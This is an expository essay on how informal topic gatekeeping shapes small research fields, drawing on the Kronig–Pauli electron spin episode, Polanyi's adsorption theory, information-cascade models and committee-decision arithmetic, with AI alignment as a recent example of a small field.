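# Informal topic gatekeeping in small research communities and what it costs

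## What is informal topic gatekeeping?

Informal topic gatekeeping is influence over which questions a research field treats as worth discussing, exercised through reputation, signals and expectations rather than formal decisions. A gatekeeper is a person or small group whose view of a topic affects whether other people work on it. Gatekeepers don't have to forbid anything or even intend to steer anyone. The practice matters most in small research communities, where a handful of people have most of the influence. It is useful because many new ideas lead nowhere and researchers' time is short. But it also causes some good ideas to be lost, and it is hard to know how many because ideas that are dropped early leave few traces.

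One case that did leave traces comes from physics. On 7 January 1925 Ralph Kronig, who was twenty, arrived in Tübingen to visit the physicist Alfred Landé. Landé showed him a manuscript by Wolfgang Pauli, a young theorist with a large reputation, which used a new two-valued number to account for the light that atoms give off in a magnetic field. Pauli offered no physical cause for the number. That evening Kronig thought the cause might be the electron turning on its own axis, in one direction or the other. Pauli was due in Tübingen the next day, and Landé said they must tell Pauli about the idea. According to Heijmans (2017), in *De Max-Planck medaille*, Pauli answered that it was quite witty but of course had nothing to do with reality. Kronig went on to Copenhagen, found little enthusiasm there either, and decided not to publish. That November two young physicists in Leiden, Samuel Goudsmit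 and George Uhlenbeck, published the same idea, which physicists now call electron spin.

Pauli had no formal authority over Kronig and didn't tell him to stop. Kronig deferred to him, in the sense that he replaced his own judgment with Pauli's. He came to regret it, and after the Leiden work appeared he resolved to "trust my own judgment more and that of others less".

Influence of this sort is hard to study because researchers have to observe a discussion that didn't take place. Political scientists had the same problem when they studied who held power in American towns. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that their colleagues looked for power only where somebody made a decision, and so missed nondecision-making, which limits a community's decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating its values, myths and procedures. They also distinguished power from influence,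 terms that others used interchangeably. In their account, A has power over B when the two disagree and B gives way for fear of a sanction. Without the threat, A has only influence. By that standard, Pauli probably influenced Kronig, whereas a doctoral student who drops a question for fear of a bad reference is under somebody's power.

Informal topic gatekeeping includes both, and they look much the same from outside. Even the person giving way can misjudge the situation. In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz describe someone who grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another person wants, then finds that he misread that person or that no punishment was ever coming.

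*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that the term "nondecision" lumps together silences that someone covertly arranged and silences that result from the general bias of a community's habits. The objection is fair, and it also applies to gatekeeping. Unless someone can identify the gatekeeper and the signal that discouraged people, "the field steered people away" may only mean that few people were interested.

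### Neighbouring practices

Peer review and hiring end in formal decisions. An editor rejects a finished paper, or a department picks one candidate over another. Someone is answerable for the choice, and the rejected author or candidate can try elsewhere. The same people often practice informal gatekeeping too, but it acts earlier and affects whether anyone writes the paper at all. Kronig, for example, never submitted a paper for a referee to review.

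Open bans, such as legal restrictions on human cloning, are also formal, and they specify fairly exactly what is off limits. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) looked for limits beyond such rules in *Forbidden Knowledge*. They interviewed 41 academic researchers, in subjects from microbiology to sociology, about knowledge that is too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce. Thirty-seven disagreed that an editor should reject a paper because its results clash with social norms. Yet most could name whole areas that they thought nobody in their field could or should study, including some that no rule prohibited, and the constraint they cited most often was simply the expectation of getting into trouble. CBS News, covering an earlier article from the same project, reported that half the scientists felt constrained by formal limits and even more by unspoken rules. The interviewees mostly discussed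 scandalous topics, and they were fewer than half of the 95 people the researchers approached, so the interviews are little help in estimating how often a small field drops a question because it looks unpromising. They are decent evidence that working scientists feel unwritten limits and can tell them from written ones.

University ethics boards are a borderline case between formal and informal gatekeeping. US rules require them for research on human subjects at institutions that take federal money, so a refusal is a formal decision. But boards change members and interpret the same rules differently, and Kempner and colleagues point out that researchers guess what their local board will allow and sometimes censor themselves. That looks like informal gatekeeping, at least when the guess is based on the board's reputation rather than the text of a rule.

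Secrecy about dangerous results resembles gatekeeping in that a few people decide what the rest should leave alone. But a gatekeeper usually expects an idea to fail, while those who keep results secret worry that the work will succeed. That worry led biologists to hold off certain recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and a group of 17 leading journals to declare in 2003 that an editor may sometimes judge a paper too harmful to print.

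Honest criticism causes more argument, because it too can end a line of work. It differs from gatekeeping because it gives a reason that the newcomer can answer. When Uhlenbeck took the idea of a spinning electron to Hendrik Lorentz, the senior figure in Dutch physics, Lorentz told him that it made the electron's self-energy come out wrong. Werner Heisenberg wrote to ask about a missing factor of two. In *The discovery of the electron spin*, a 1971 lecture, Goudsmit admits that he had no idea which factor Heisenberg meant. But Llewellyn Thomas, a young physicist in Copenhagen, showed that relativity accounted for the missing factor. Nobody could have answered Pauli's remark to Kronig in this way, because the surviving version contains nothing to calculate.

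It would still be wrong to call Pauli a censor. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) defines scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality, and Pauli seems to have sincerely thought the idea was wrong. Gatekeeping is broader, because a sincere judgment can close a topic as effectively as a cynical one. Outsiders can seldom tell the two apart, according to the paper, because reviewers rarely reveal other motives and people whose work deserves rejection may honestly believe they were censored. Comparing how reviewers treat otherwise identical proposals can sometimes settle the question, but a small field almost never has such proposals to compare. In one study the paper cites, ethics boards were more likely to refuse proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise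 identical proposals about women and minorities, and they gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, that they applied inconsistently.

An idea can be neglected without any gatekeeping. The American physicist Arthur Compton suggested a rotating electron in print in 1921, for reasons that Goudsmit calls wrong and unconvincing, and the suggestion was not taken up. Copenhagen's response to Kronig is much harder to classify. Niels Bohr, who led the physicists there, wrote to Kronig in March 1926 that he and his colleague Hendrik Kramers had hardly grasped the importance of the idea at the time. By that account, the Copenhagen physicists failed to see why the idea mattered, and nobody there discouraged Kronig. But to a twenty-year-old who had just heard Pauli's joke, Bohr's lack of interest was a signal, and Heijmans gives the lack of enthusiasm in both towns as the reason Kronig kept the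 idea back. This counts as gatekeeping under the definition above because Copenhagen's view changed what Kronig did, but it is about as weak a case as the definition allows.

### Why size matters

In a large science, a newcomer whose idea is disliked by one expert can ask others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a newcomer will carry on if at least one respected person is encouraging, and that each respected person would dismiss a certain good idea with probability 0.6. With one person to ask, the newcomer gives up the idea 60% of the time. With three, this falls to about 22% (0.6³), and with ten to less than 1%. These calculations assume that the experts judge independently, but ten people who trained together and trust the same senior colleague may be closer to one judge than to ten.

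Adding judges also lets more bad ideas through. If each judge rejects a bad idea nine times in ten, a single judge lets through 10% of bad ideas, but ten independent judges let through about 65%, because an idea needs only one judge's approval. A false rejection is when a field discourages or ignores a good idea, and a false admission is when it spends effort on a poor one. In this toy example, adding judges reduces false rejections but increases false admissions. To reduce both, the judges would have to get better at telling good ideas from bad ones.

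False admissions do harm because hearing, judging or pursuing an idea can take up a lot of researchers' time. Goudsmit recalls that when physicists gathered in Leiden to celebrate Lorentz's jubilee, there were daily meetings with Bohr, Einstein and the Leiden professor Paul Ehrenfest about the problem of spin. If spin had been a mistake, those meetings would have wasted these physicists' time, and a field with only three or four such people can't spare much of it.

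Diana Crane recalls in *How Scientists Communicate* (1989) that the first sociologists to study ties among researchers, in the 1960s, did not know whether scientists formed social groups or merely read each other's work. Her book *Invisible Colleges* (1972), which drew on 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, defined an invisible college as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a ..." (as reproduced in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*). An article she published in 1969 found that a tie to even one of the highly productive scientists brought less productive colleagues into a large network of influence. It also found that the network was open to outsiders, since people named scientists from outside the area as often as those inside it. Crane later called the book's model highly speculative and its data very limited, though she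 thought most later studies had supported it.

Crane studied how scientists communicate. The activist Jo Freeman (1972) wrote about power inside such circles in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the US women's liberation movement, where many groups prided themselves on having no leaders. She argued that a group without formal structure always develops an informal one, and that its elite is simply a set of friends who happen to take part in the same politics, not a conspiracy. Since the group never gave these friends their power, it can't take it away. Freeman didn't think informal structures were inevitably bad, and she thought the healthiest groups often have both formal rules and two or more competing circles of friends, because the other members can choose between them. Her argument rests on experience of political groups, not on measurement. In a science, unlike in those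 groups, evidence can eventually overrule the friends, but only if somebody gathers it.

Physics in 1925 had a competing circle around Ehrenfest in Leiden, and Goudsmit's account suggests that it contributed a good deal to the discovery of spin. Ehrenfest told Goudsmit that the idea was nice, though it might be wrong, and that he had no reputation to lose. Uhlenbeck recalled that he got scared after talking to Lorentz and asked Ehrenfest not to send off his and Goudsmit's note, but Ehrenfest had already sent it. Ehrenfest had also taken in the young Enrico Fermi after a semester in Göttingen discouraged him so much that he meant to give up physics. Goudsmit was "dead certain" that things would have gone differently if Kronig had stayed in Leiden. Goudsmit was not impartial, since he was Ehrenfest's student and Kronig's rival for the credit, but the same idea did get different receptions in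 two places within a year.

In a small field, the few senior people know each other, review each other's work and often advise the same funders. If one of them rejects a newcomer's topic, the others are likely to reject it too, and the newcomer may lose a salary as well as an audience. AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, is a recent field that started out roughly this way. For much of its history, its leading researchers, their critics and their funders largely knew one another.

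### Four questions for a historical case

Stories like Kronig's are easy to collect and easy to misread, not least because people remember the dismissed ideas that turned out right and forget the rest (survivorship bias). Four questions help to tell a real loss from a good anecdote:

1. Was the idea available at the time?
2. Is there a record that influential people discouraged it?
3. Did later evidence, and not fashion, support it?
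4. Could earlier work have succeeded with the tools then available?

Kronig explained his idea of electron spin to Landé and Pauli in January 1925. He later wrote to Kramers that everything in Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit's letter to *Nature* had occurred to him by that January.

The discouragement is well documented, though mostly in later accounts. In March 1926 Thomas wrote to Goudsmit that Pauli had ridiculed Kronig's idea so much that "no one else heard anything of it". This was a slight overstatement, since Kronig did bring it up in Copenhagen. Heijmans notes that recollections differ over Pauli's exact words but agree on the message. Compton's earlier suggestion does not meet the criterion of discouragement, because although it persuaded nobody, there is no sign that anyone warned people off it.

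A dismissed direction is vindicated when evidence or proof shows it to be fruitful, which is different from its becoming popular. On later evidence, the case of spin is about as strong as such cases get. Spin fitted a new interpretation of the hydrogen spectrum that Goudsmit and Uhlenbeck had just worked out, which predicted a line that experimenters kept seeing but earlier theory had ruled out. Thomas's calculation then removed the factor-of-two discrepancy. Pauli had still refused to believe in spin, but after seeing that calculation he sent Goudsmit a postcard saying that he now did.

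It is less clear whether Kronig could have succeeded in January 1925. Goudsmit says no, or at least that the material which convinced people did not yet exist, because the new reading of the hydrogen spectrum and the quantum numbers that made Pauli's scheme easy to follow both came later. But Goudsmit introduced those quantum numbers in May and worked out the hydrogen spectrum with Uhlenbeck that summer, both with pencil and paper, and the "forbidden" line was already in the laboratory data. The theory of relativity that Thomas needed was twenty years old. So the tools existed, and Kronig lacked some months of work and a reason to do it, although Goudsmit doubts that he would have cared about the forbidden line. Pauli's joke can hardly have delayed physics by more than the ten months from January to November 1925. According to Goudsmit, when the Leiden paper came out, Kronig published two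 articles to prove it wrong.

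## How can a few people steer a field without forbidding anything?

After one remark from Pauli, Kronig himself decided not to publish his idea of electron spin. Most steering works like this. A respected person gives a signal, sometimes carelessly, and other people decide what to work on in response. They may fear trouble, believe that the respected person knows better, or never notice that there was a new topic to consider. These causes often overlap, but they leave different evidence, and a topic neglected for one reason may not reopen in the same way as a topic neglected for another.

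### Anticipated disapproval

Suppose a senior researcher says over lunch that a certain question is a strange thing to spend a year on. A junior colleague still thinks the question is good, but worries about a weaker reference letter and fewer invitations, so they pick another question and stop mentioning this one in public. The next newcomer finds nobody working on the question or defending it, assumes others agree with the senior researcher, and expects even more disapproval than the junior colleague did, though the senior researcher may have forgotten the remark by then.

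Fear of a bad reception can steer researchers away from a topic even if nobody is punished. The fear is probably stronger where a few funders and forums serve a whole field, as in AI alignment for much of its history. It can also be realistic. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that expert evaluators gave novel research proposals lower scores, and that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty. Their study was about novelty in general, not topics that a particular leader dislikes, but it suggests that people with unusual ideas do get a cooler reception.

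The junior colleague in this story never changed her mind about the question, so new evidence in its favour would do little to bring her back. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) note in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that conformity based on sanctions tends to be rigid and that small shocks don't break it, though a change in expectations can. They cite the economist Timur Kuran's point that people become more willing to voice opposition once they believe the government will fall. Researchers in a field might likewise find that several of them had privately liked a topic all along.

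### Deference and the information cascade

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, people comparing the lengths of lines went along with a group's plainly wrong answer. They may not have wanted to stand out, but Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that they may also have treated the other answers as evidence. Similarly, a researcher who drops a topic after a leader dismisses it may be afraid, or she may have concluded that the leader is probably right.

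The main result of the 1992 paper is that the second possibility can lead a whole group astray even if everyone in it reasons correctly. In an information cascade, each person reasonably copies earlier judgments, so later agreement adds no evidence.

To see how one starts, suppose that researchers consider an idea one after another, and each either works on it or dismisses it. Everyone sees the earlier decisions but not the private impressions behind them. The idea is as likely to be good as bad, and each researcher's impression is right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

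A good idea makes an unfavourable impression 30% of the time and a bad idea does so 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an unfavourable impression multiplies the odds that the idea is good by 3/7, and a favourable one multiplies them by 7/3.

1. The first judge has an unfavourable impression. The odds fall from even to 3 to 7, and the judge dismisses the idea.
2. The second judge can work out what the first one thought. If the second impression is favourable, the two cancel and the odds are even again. Assume that a judge who faces a tie follows their own impression. Then a second dismissal shows that the second impression was unfavourable too.
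3. The third judge sees two dismissals but has a favourable impression. The odds are now

$$\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{7}{3}=\frac{3}{7},$$

which is a 30% chance that the idea is good. So the third judge dismisses it.

The third judge would have dismissed the idea whatever their own impression was, so the fourth judge learns nothing from this decision. The fourth judge is therefore in the same position as the third and also dismisses the idea, as does everyone after that. Eventually a hundred people may have dismissed the idea based on only two impressions.

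The first two judges both get an unfavourable impression of a good idea with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both get a favourable one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they disagree, their impressions cancel and the third and fourth judges start afresh. The field eventually settles one way or the other, so it wrongly dismisses the idea with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%. Adding more judges doesn't lower that probability, because the first pair to agree settles the matter, and there is a 58% chance that the first two judges agree.

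Other ways of judging the same good idea give different results:

| How the field judges a good idea | Chance that it wrongly dismisses it |
|---|---|
| One judge decides alone | 30% |
| Everyone follows a leader who is right 71% of the time | 29% |
| Cascade in which judges toss a coin at a tie | 24.7% |
| Cascade in which judges follow their own impression at a tie | 15.5% |
| Majority of 11 independent judges | 7.8% |
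| Majority of 21 independent judges | 2.6% |

The 1992 paper uses the coin-toss rule. This makes the second judge's decision harder to interpret, so a third judge with a favourable impression should give the idea a 43% chance instead of 30%, but still dismisses it. Exactly how much harm a cascade does depends on details like this one, but under either rule the field does worse than a fairly small committee whose members decide separately.

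In research, only rejections can cascade, because an acceptance ends the process. The same paper illustrates this with its own submission to a journal. If a second referee knows that another journal turned the paper down, and a third knows about both rejections, each has more reason to reject it. A newcomer who takes an idea from one expert to the next, hoping for a single yes, is in much the same position. With the numbers above, ten independent experts would almost never all dismiss a good idea. If each hears about the earlier answers, 9% of good ideas fail with the first two experts and can never recover. But the cascade also stops 49% of bad ideas, whereas at least one of ten independent experts would accept 97% of them.

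### Isn't it reasonable to defer?

Following the crowd is usually reasonable. In this example, a researcher who ignores everyone else is wrong 30% of the time, while one who joins late and follows the crowd is wrong 15.5% of the time. Leaders also tend to become leaders by being right, so their opinion should count for more than a newcomer's. After the responses from Pauli and Copenhagen, Kronig was roughly in the third judge's position, and by the arithmetic above he was right to give up. However, a lack of interest is weaker evidence than a considered dismissal.

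All this can still leave the group worse off. A third judge who dismisses the idea has a 70% chance of being right. Acting on the favourable impression would probably be a mistake, but it would let later judges know that somebody had seen something in the idea. The third judge would take the risk of being wrong, and the others would benefit. Economists call this an information externality, and it can arise without anybody being timid or foolish. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research that followed the 1992 paper, describes a model in which people who overrate their own judgment improve everyone else's decisions, because their choices reveal what they privately think.

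A slightly better judge can make a field's decisions worse by speaking first. Suppose the leader is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%. After the leader dismisses an idea, a second judge with a favourable impression should give it a 49% chance of being good. So the second judge defers, everyone else does too, and the field's decision rests on one person's impression. The field then wrongly dismisses 29% of good ideas, nearly twice as many as a field of equals with the same rule for ties. The 1992 paper proves that everyone after the second judge would be better off if the first judge were slightly less accurate than the others instead of slightly more accurate.

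In this example, following a leader does as well as the cascade among equals if the leader is right about 84.5% of the time, and as well as a majority of 11 independent newcomers if the leader is right about 92% of the time. Some leaders may be that reliable on questions close to their own work, but this is less plausible for topics that are new to everybody, which are the topics at issue here. The problem of following a leader is old. According to the survey, the Talmud records that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority.

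In real fields the loss may be larger than the simple model implies. Forming an impression of a paper means reading it, which takes time. Once a cascade has begun, that impression can't affect the decision, so researchers have no reason to read the paper. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people in a cascade stop gathering their own information if doing so takes even a little effort.

People also tend to count copied opinions as if they were independent. In the example, someone who sees ten dismissals and has no impression yet should give the idea a 15.5% chance of being good, because only the first two dismissals carry information. Someone who takes all ten for separate judgments would put the chance at about 1 in 4,800. People can also treat an absence of work as evidence against an idea. The survey describes a model in which people see only how many others have adopted something. Those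 who believe they have arrived late, and see few adopters, infer that many earlier people considered it and said no. Researchers reason the same way when they assume that a good question would already have been answered.

In principle cascades are fragile, which is their main difference from anticipated disapproval. However many people have joined one, a single public finding as reliable as one judge's impression is enough to make the next person consult their own impression again. But findings about a research topic mostly come from people who work on it, so a cascade of dismissals removes the people most likely to produce one. In the survey's example, everyone can see the result of any option that is tried. The first option yields 1, which looks good enough that nobody tries the second, which would have yielded 2.

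### Do experts really behave like this?

Cascades are easy to produce in a laboratory. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had people take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Each person saw one private draw and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible.

Scientists who judge real proposals also respond to each other. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) ran field experiments in two grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects, for *Conservatism Gets Funded?* They showed evaluators scores from others that were either higher or lower than their own, and the lower scores had more influence. If that holds for topics as well as grants, a leader's doubts will spread further than a leader's enthusiasm, which the symmetrical model above leaves out.

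The best evidence against the idea that the first speaker sways a group's decision comes from an experiment at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 1,544 mostly borderline papers into two groups. They asked the most favourable reviewer of each paper in the first group to open its discussion, and the least favourable reviewer in the second. Where a reviewer did open the discussion, the openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a six-point scale, so the intervention changed who spoke first. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. The difference is small enough to be chance, and herding would have led to more acceptances in the first group.

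I would expect this from the cascade model.

In the trial, every reviewer had already written an independent review that the others could read before anybody opened the discussion. Openers were also chosen by their scores rather than their fame. The trial is good evidence that speaking first has little influence among people who have already committed themselves in writing, but it doesn't show much about what happens when a newcomer asks a famous physicist over dinner whether an idea is worth pursuing.

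### Absorption into a familiar idea

A leader can also shut down a topic by being too quick to call it familiar. A newcomer presents an idea, and a respected listener remarks, perhaps kindly, that it is a version of something the field already knows. The audience then applies its existing verdict on the older idea to the new one. Nobody discusses what was new, and after a few attempts the newcomer stops bringing it up.

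Jan Kulveit described this habit in *Conceptual Rounding Errors* (2025), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI alignment takes place. A conceptual rounding error occurs when a new idea partly overlaps with a familiar one and the listener simplifies it to the familiar one, as if rounding a number. The post opens with readers who learn that an interesting new post is "just old Paul's idea again", or Eliezer's. Paul and Eliezer are presumably Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the field's most influential early thinkers.

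The main example concerns what might go wrong inside an AI system. A mesa-optimizer is a learned part of the system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. It can arise because finding an optimizer is often the easiest way to solve a training problem. Subagents are distinct agent-like parts whose aims may conflict. Kulveit thinks a system could well start out with such parts, or pick up inner conflicts by learning from humans. A listener who hears "mesa-optimizers" will ask how training produced an optimizer and what goal it pursues, and may never ask how several conflicting parts behave together. Kulveit guesses that only a minority of alignment researchers have a coherent version of each of the overlapping ideas in this area.

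That is only a guess, and the post doesn't trace any particular idea that the field lost this way. One reader found some of the post's shorter examples unconvincing and asked for links. Another replied that rounding usefully merges ideas whose differences matter only to their authors. This is a fairly strong point, because a small field that treated every renamed idea as new would soon have more ideas than it could consider. Kulveit accepts that people can't think without compressing ideas, and suggests remembering the cases in which two similar ideas lead to different predictions. If there are no such cases, merging the ideas probably does little harm.

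A comparison with an older idea can be accurate and still mislead. Another commenter recalls that John von Neumann reportedly called John Nash's work on games trivial and "just a fixed point theorem". Nash's proof did rest on a fixed point theorem, but it also covered games that von Neumann's own earlier theorem did not.

### Control of vocabulary

Once people have merged several ideas, a shared name makes them hard to separate again. A leader coins or adopts a term, and others use it in papers, talks and job advertisements. Newcomers use it too, because they want to be understood. Anything the term leaves out now takes a paragraph to explain, and people cut that paragraph first from a short talk or a grant application, so the next group of students learns the term without the explanation. Kulveit recalls that different terms for trouble inside AI systems were prominent at different times,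 and that people treated the remaining ideas as versions of whichever term was then in favour.

A name can do more damage when people attach it to a false version of an idea. Eric Drexler points out in *When Ideas Round to False* that complex ideas often need conditions and qualifiers to remain true, and that people drop these as the ideas spread. Sometimes the simplified version is false but catchy, and it replaces the original. A respected critic can then correctly refute the catchy version, and listeners will conclude that the original has been refuted too. An author who objects that they never made the refuted claim sounds evasive.

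It is usually hard to show that a gatekeeper is responsible for the spread of a term. Terms also spread because they are convenient, and the person who coined one may be the first to object to how others use it. The clearest sign of steering would be a leader who insists on the old term after someone has explained what it leaves out.

### What students read and what earns praise

A supervisor can lead students away from a topic without advising against it, by leaving it out of their early reading. Students learn from the first papers they read which questions exist and what a good answer looks like. Praise for work on one of those questions leads to more work of the same kind. A few years later, the student is good at that work, has something to lose by changing direction, and chooses what new students read.

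Students are also especially likely to defer. Bikhchandani and colleagues call teachers natural opinion leaders because they are better informed. They also cite experiments in which people were more open to influence when they were less certain of their own judgment and more likely to imitate someone else after failing at a task. Uncertainty and failure are both common among new researchers.

Shared training can also cancel the advantage of a committee. If all 11 judges in the table had learned to share a single impression, their majority would be wrong 30% of the time, even if they voted in secret. Real students fall somewhere between this and full independence, since they read other things and argue with their teachers.

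Praise can also encourage work on a topic, as Ehrenfest's did in Leiden. But when teaching steers students away from a topic, there may be no remark to quote and no frightened student to interview. Researchers then have to look for indirect signs, such as who enters a field, and with what ideas, after one of its leading scientists dies.

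## When does ruling topics out save more than it loses?

The chemist Michael Polanyi spent more than ten years defending a theory that Albert Einstein had rejected in person. He later argued that science needs the kind of authority Einstein had used against him, and his is the best-known defence of gatekeeping by someone who had been subjected to it.

Polanyi's theory was about adsorption, the sticking of gas molecules to a solid surface. In 1914, as a newly qualified doctor in Budapest, he proposed that a surface attracts gas over some distance, so the molecules can pile up several layers deep. From 1916 the American chemist Irving Langmuir developed a rival theory in which electrical forces hold a single layer. Langmuir also had a simple formula for the fraction of the surface that gas covers at a given pressure. Polanyi had no such formula and couldn't say what the attracting force was.

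In 1921 Polanyi presented the theory at the Berlin institute of Fritz Haber, a Nobel laureate, who had invited Einstein to listen. *Polányi kontra Einstein*, by the historian Gábor Palló, describes how both men flatly rejected it. They said that electrical forces were too weak to hold several layers and that the first layer would screen the others from the surface. Polanyi, who was thirty and a recent immigrant, feared that his career was over. Nine years later the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate a weak attraction between neutral atoms, which intervening molecules don't screen and which reaches beyond a single layer. Polanyi thought he had won, but most leading chemists had lost interest in the subject by then. In 1932 Langmuir received the Nobel Prize and argued against multiple layers in his lecture, without mentioning Polanyi.

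### Polanyi's defence

Looking back on the affair in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, Polanyi (1963) called the authority of current scientific opinion indispensable, though he called its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". He didn't think more modest leaders would solve the problem. In his view, an opinion that claims only to be probable still commits people to something beyond the evidence, so it is no easier to justify than one that claims certainty.

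Polanyi had set out the full argument a year earlier in *The Republic of Science* (1962), where he compared scientists to people doing an enormous jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Nobody directs them. Each watches what the others fit and looks for the next piece that has become possible. Presumably this works only if people can mostly trust the pieces already in place, and Polanyi thought that cranks, frauds and bunglers would swamp the journals if nobody kept them out. Referees can't test every claim, so they often have to turn a paper down because its conclusions look unsound in the light of current knowledge. Polanyi accepted that some good work would suffer, but wrote that "these risks have to be taken". He also wrote that where scientific opinion is weak, unsound reputations grow, and politics and business determine who gets the jobs.

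Polanyi's example of a successful dismissal is from 1947, when Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up astonishing amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments, but they didn't believe the results or think the experiments worth repeating, and as far as Polanyi could tell, they missed nothing by ignoring them.

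The molecular biologist Gunther Stent made a related argument in 1972. He called a claim premature if no simple series of logical steps connects it to accepted knowledge, and thought scientists were right to ignore such claims because they would otherwise be overwhelmed by false leads. Polanyi's theory fit this definition quite well in 1921, since nobody could connect it to any known force. Ernest Hook later edited a book of responses to Stent's proposal.

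### Does his own case support him?

The rejection of Polanyi's adsorption theory was reasonable in 1921. Einstein and Haber gave reasons that Polanyi could in principle answer, which is more than Kronig got from Pauli. But his own experiments in the 1920s didn't settle the matter, and he couldn't answer the objections until London's calculation existed. The loss from the 1921 rejection was therefore probably a good deal smaller than the decades of neglect that followed would suggest.

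Polanyi's theory was vindicated for only part of the range he claimed, and Langmuir's was not simply wrong, although Polanyi complained in a letter to a friend that it was. According to Palló, chemists now distinguish physical adsorption, in which binding is weak and several layers can form, from chemical adsorption, in which binding is stronger and Langmuir's single layer applies. *Langmuir's Theory of Adsorption*, a centennial review by Swenson and Stadie (2019), credits Langmuir's model with capturing the key physics of molecular interactions at interfaces.

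The story is awkward for Polanyi's argument because neither Einstein nor Haber, who judged his theory, did research on adsorption. Haber's institute had a group of specialists under Herbert Freundlich, and a member of that group recalled that they were quite happy with the theory. In Polanyi's account of scientific authority, each scientist can judge only a small area, these areas overlap, and sound standards spread along chains of overlapping neighbours, with no one in authority over the rest. At the seminar, though, two very famous men from neighbouring fields outweighed the people who worked on the subject. In a small field the chain may have only one link, because everyone who could judge a proposal has the same few neighbours.

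Polanyi also benefited from starting out in a place where the views of leading physicists hadn't taken hold. He admitted that he would never have devised his theory if he had known more about the physics of the day, and that it passed as a doctoral thesis in 1917 because the professor of theoretical physics in Budapest didn't know that physics either. He then needed to be in Berlin, where he met Fritz London, to make the theory defensible. He could remain stubborn about it because Haber liked his work on crystals and gave him a department in 1923.

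Whether a strict field does better than a tolerant one depends on how common good ideas are, how often judges are wrong, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. One correct dismissal and one mistaken one aren't enough to decide the question.

### One shared judgment or five separate ones

The earlier toy example, in which each judge rejects 60% of good ideas and admits 10% of bad ones, left out how rare good ideas are and how much they are worth. Suppose, again for illustration, a field receives 100 proposals, of which 5 are good. If the whole field follows one judge, it pursues 5 × 0.4 = 2 good ideas and 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 bad ones.

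Now suppose there are five independent judges and a proposal needs the backing of only one. A good proposal fails with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and a bad one gets through with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The field then pursues about 4.6 good ideas and 38.9 bad ones.

So the open arrangement finds 2.6 more good ideas and has to pursue 32 more proposals in all. If a good idea is worth *V* and pursuing any proposal costs *c*, openness pays when

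$$2.61\,V > 32.0\,c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad V > 12.3\,c.$$

If a proposal takes one person six months, a good idea has to be worth more than about six years of one person's work. Electron spin surely was, but many respectable ideas are worth less, and a field that mostly produces such ideas would be better off following the single judge.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out the general theory behind calculations like this one. They compared organisations in which one approval is enough with organisations in which everybody must approve, and also treated committees that require some number in between. Applied to the same 100 proposals, their formulas give:

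| Rule | Good ideas pursued (of 5) | Bad ideas pursued (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared judgment | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Any one of five independent judges | 4.6 | 38.9 |
| At least two of five independent judges | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| All five independent judges | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The last row describes a field where any one of five respected people can veto a topic. It would pursue one good idea in about 2,000 proposals. Requiring two backers beats the single judge on both counts, because two independent mistakes in favour of the same bad idea are rare. The advantage comes entirely from combining separate opinions. Sah and Stiglitz point out that enough fallible judges, suitably arranged, could sort proposals almost perfectly, and that only the amount of judging required prevents it.

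The judges in the table are equally strict, each rejecting 60% of good proposals when asked alone, yet the field loses 3 of 5 good ideas under the first rule and only 0.4 under the second. Most of that difference comes from whether the judges make the same mistakes. If one backer is enough but all five judges share a single judgment on half of the proposals, perhaps because of shared training or an information cascade, the field pursues about 3.3 good ideas and 24.2 bad ones, halfway between the first two rows. A newcomer who assumes that five judges give them five independent chances would therefore overestimate their odds of finding a backer.

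This also means that people who complain about harsh leaders can miss the problem, which may be that the leaders agree too much. As long as one yes is enough, five harsh judges who disagree with one another lose few good ideas, and may lose fewer than five kinder judges who always agree. If the kinder judges each rejected only 30% of good ideas, but always the same 30%, the field would lose 1.5 good ideas out of 5, nearly four times as many as with the harsh judges.

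### When the strict field wins

If only 1 of the 100 proposals is good and everything else stays the same, the single judge lets through an average of 0.4 good ideas and 9.9 bad ones, while the open arrangement lets through 0.9 good and 40.5 bad. The open arrangement is then better only if a good idea is worth at least about 60 times the effort of pursuing a proposal, or thirty years of one person's work in the example above.

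Suppose pursuing one proposal takes one unit of resources and a good idea is worth 30 units. If 5 in 100 proposals are good, the open field has a net gain of about 95 units, compared with 48.5 for the strict field. If only 1 in 100 is good, the strict field still gains 1.7 units, while the open field loses nearly 14 and would have done better to pursue no proposals.

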